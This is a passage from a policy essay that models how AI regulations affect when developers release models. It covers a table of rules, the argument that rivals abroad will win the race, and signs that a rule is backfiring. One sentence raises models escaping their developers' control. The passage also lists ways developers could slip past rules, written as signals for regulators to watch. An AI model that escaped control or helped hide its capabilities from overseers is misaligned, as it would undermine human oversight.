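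Fines under the California law go up to $1 million per violation. If deploying a model costs $1 billion, the maximum fine corresponds to 0.01 in the running example and raises the threshold by 0.1%. The state's attorney general may or may not sue, but that uncertainty hardly matters when the fine is so small. The reports might matter more, by giving customers, insurers or rivals information they would not otherwise have.

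The last column below gives the likely effect on the first developer to release, compared with having no such rule.

| Rule | What is unpredictable | Whom it strikes | Are earlier releases exempt? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Timing, target and grounds | The newest models of one company | No, though older models stayed available | Slightly later release, more private use |
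| Federal review of new models | The criteria, for companies that haven't seen them | Developers about to release, above all smaller ones | Mostly, since review comes before release | Later only if review is slow or costly |
| White House Accord | How long audits take and what follows from them | The six signatories | No, but there is no penalty | Almost none |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | How strictly the Commission enforces it | Developers that sell in Europe | Until August 2027, if on the market before August 2025 | Slight hurry before the cut-off, slight delay after it |
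| California and New York laws | Whether the state sues | Large developers | Partly, since California's release reports cover only new or changed models | Almost none |

None of these rules resembles Nguyen Huu's regulator, and none sets a speed limit. The June order comes closest to a random shutdown, but it was temporary and applied to only one company.

### Would strict rules hand the lead to rivals abroad?

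Critics of regulation often reply that a country that slows its developers will lose to one that doesn't. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this argument through American politics. In a Paris speech in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

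The running example supports part of the objection. Suppose a rule charges a domestic firm 5 to deploy and its foreign rival nothing. The domestic firm prefers leading to following only when

37.5Y − 15 − 44.7 × (Y/1.83)^1.71 > 21.1 × (Y/2.75)^1.71,

that is, above a market level of about 0.65. The foreign firm is then safe from preemption and can wait until 0.64, as a lone firm would. So the rule does give away the lead, but it also delays the first deployment from 0.37 to 0.64, further than the 0.55 that results when both firms pay. A smaller charge of 2 would delay it only to about 0.47, because the foreign firm would still have to move before the domestic one was ready to lead.

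This result holds only if there is a single foreign rival. If two foreign firms escaped the rule, they would race each other to roughly 0.37, so the domestic firm would lose its lead and the technology would arrive no later. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many capable developers are beyond the regulator's reach, and whether they are as careful as the firms the rule holds back.

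Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that national security should decide the matter, but denies that deregulation serves it. The first reason is that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so Abiri sees little sense in giving up safety rules for a brief advantage. But these figures, which are from 2025, also support an argument against regulation. At that pace, China would have closed the remaining gap in about four more months, so even a short delay could have ended the United States' lead. Abiri has to answer that such a short lead is not worth much, which is less convincing if whoever is ahead at a decisive moment stays ahead.

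Abiri's second reason is that good rules needn't slow companies much. Most of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. A limit on factory emissions is not very similar to a law that delays a product in a race, so the comparison is only suggestive. Abiri also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability paralyses companies. This is an argument for predictable regulation, so it doesn't support a regulator who hopes to slow companies by surprising them.

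The third reason is that some dangers cross borders. If powerful models help people make biological weapons, or escape their developers' control, a country isn't safe merely because its own companies built them first. This is the strongest part of the reply, but it doesn't show that a foreign rival would also slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results on mutual restraint might apply to the United States and China. If they do, the two countries will hold back only if the danger they share is great enough and each can see what the other is doing. A domestic rule doesn't create either condition by itself.

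Sudden restrictions also create a problem abroad. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the June order created uncertainty among allies that had relied on the withdrawn models for cybersecurity. A foreign government that has lost access once may prefer a supplier that Washington can't restrict, even if its models are worse.

### Signs that a scheme is backfiring

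A burst of releases just before a rule takes effect is the most visible sign of rushing. The evidence is stronger if unusually few releases follow in the next few weeks, because developers have then probably brought releases forward. It is also stronger if the models released early share weaknesses that later versions quickly fix. If the rule exempts earlier releases, a developer might also present a substantially new model as an update to an exempt one, so the regulator needs to compare the models' capabilities rather than their names.

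Applications that arrive with tests missing suggest that developers are racing each other for places in the approval queue. The regulator could record the share of applications that need major additions and how many companies change a model after submitting it. If both rise, the regulator would have a reason to stop reviewing applications in the order they arrive.

A shift to internal use is harder to detect and may matter most. Suppose developers start waiting six months between finishing a model and releasing it, instead of two. Release dates wouldn't show how they use the extra time. The delay could be a success if they spend it on testing, but it's a failure if they spend it using the model to build its successor, with no outside scrutiny and no public sign of how far ahead they are.

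To tell them apart, an auditor would need to record when training ended, when staff began to use the model, how much computing power they gave it, and what they used it for. The Accord's auditors could collect these dates, but Gan notes that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. California's summaries of internal risks go to the state.

Releases to selected partners need the same attention. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group, which kept it away from most potential attackers and may well have been the safer choice. But if a developer expands such a release from a few dozen organisations to thousands and still calls it limited, the model has in effect reached the market without being subject to whatever rule applies to a public launch.
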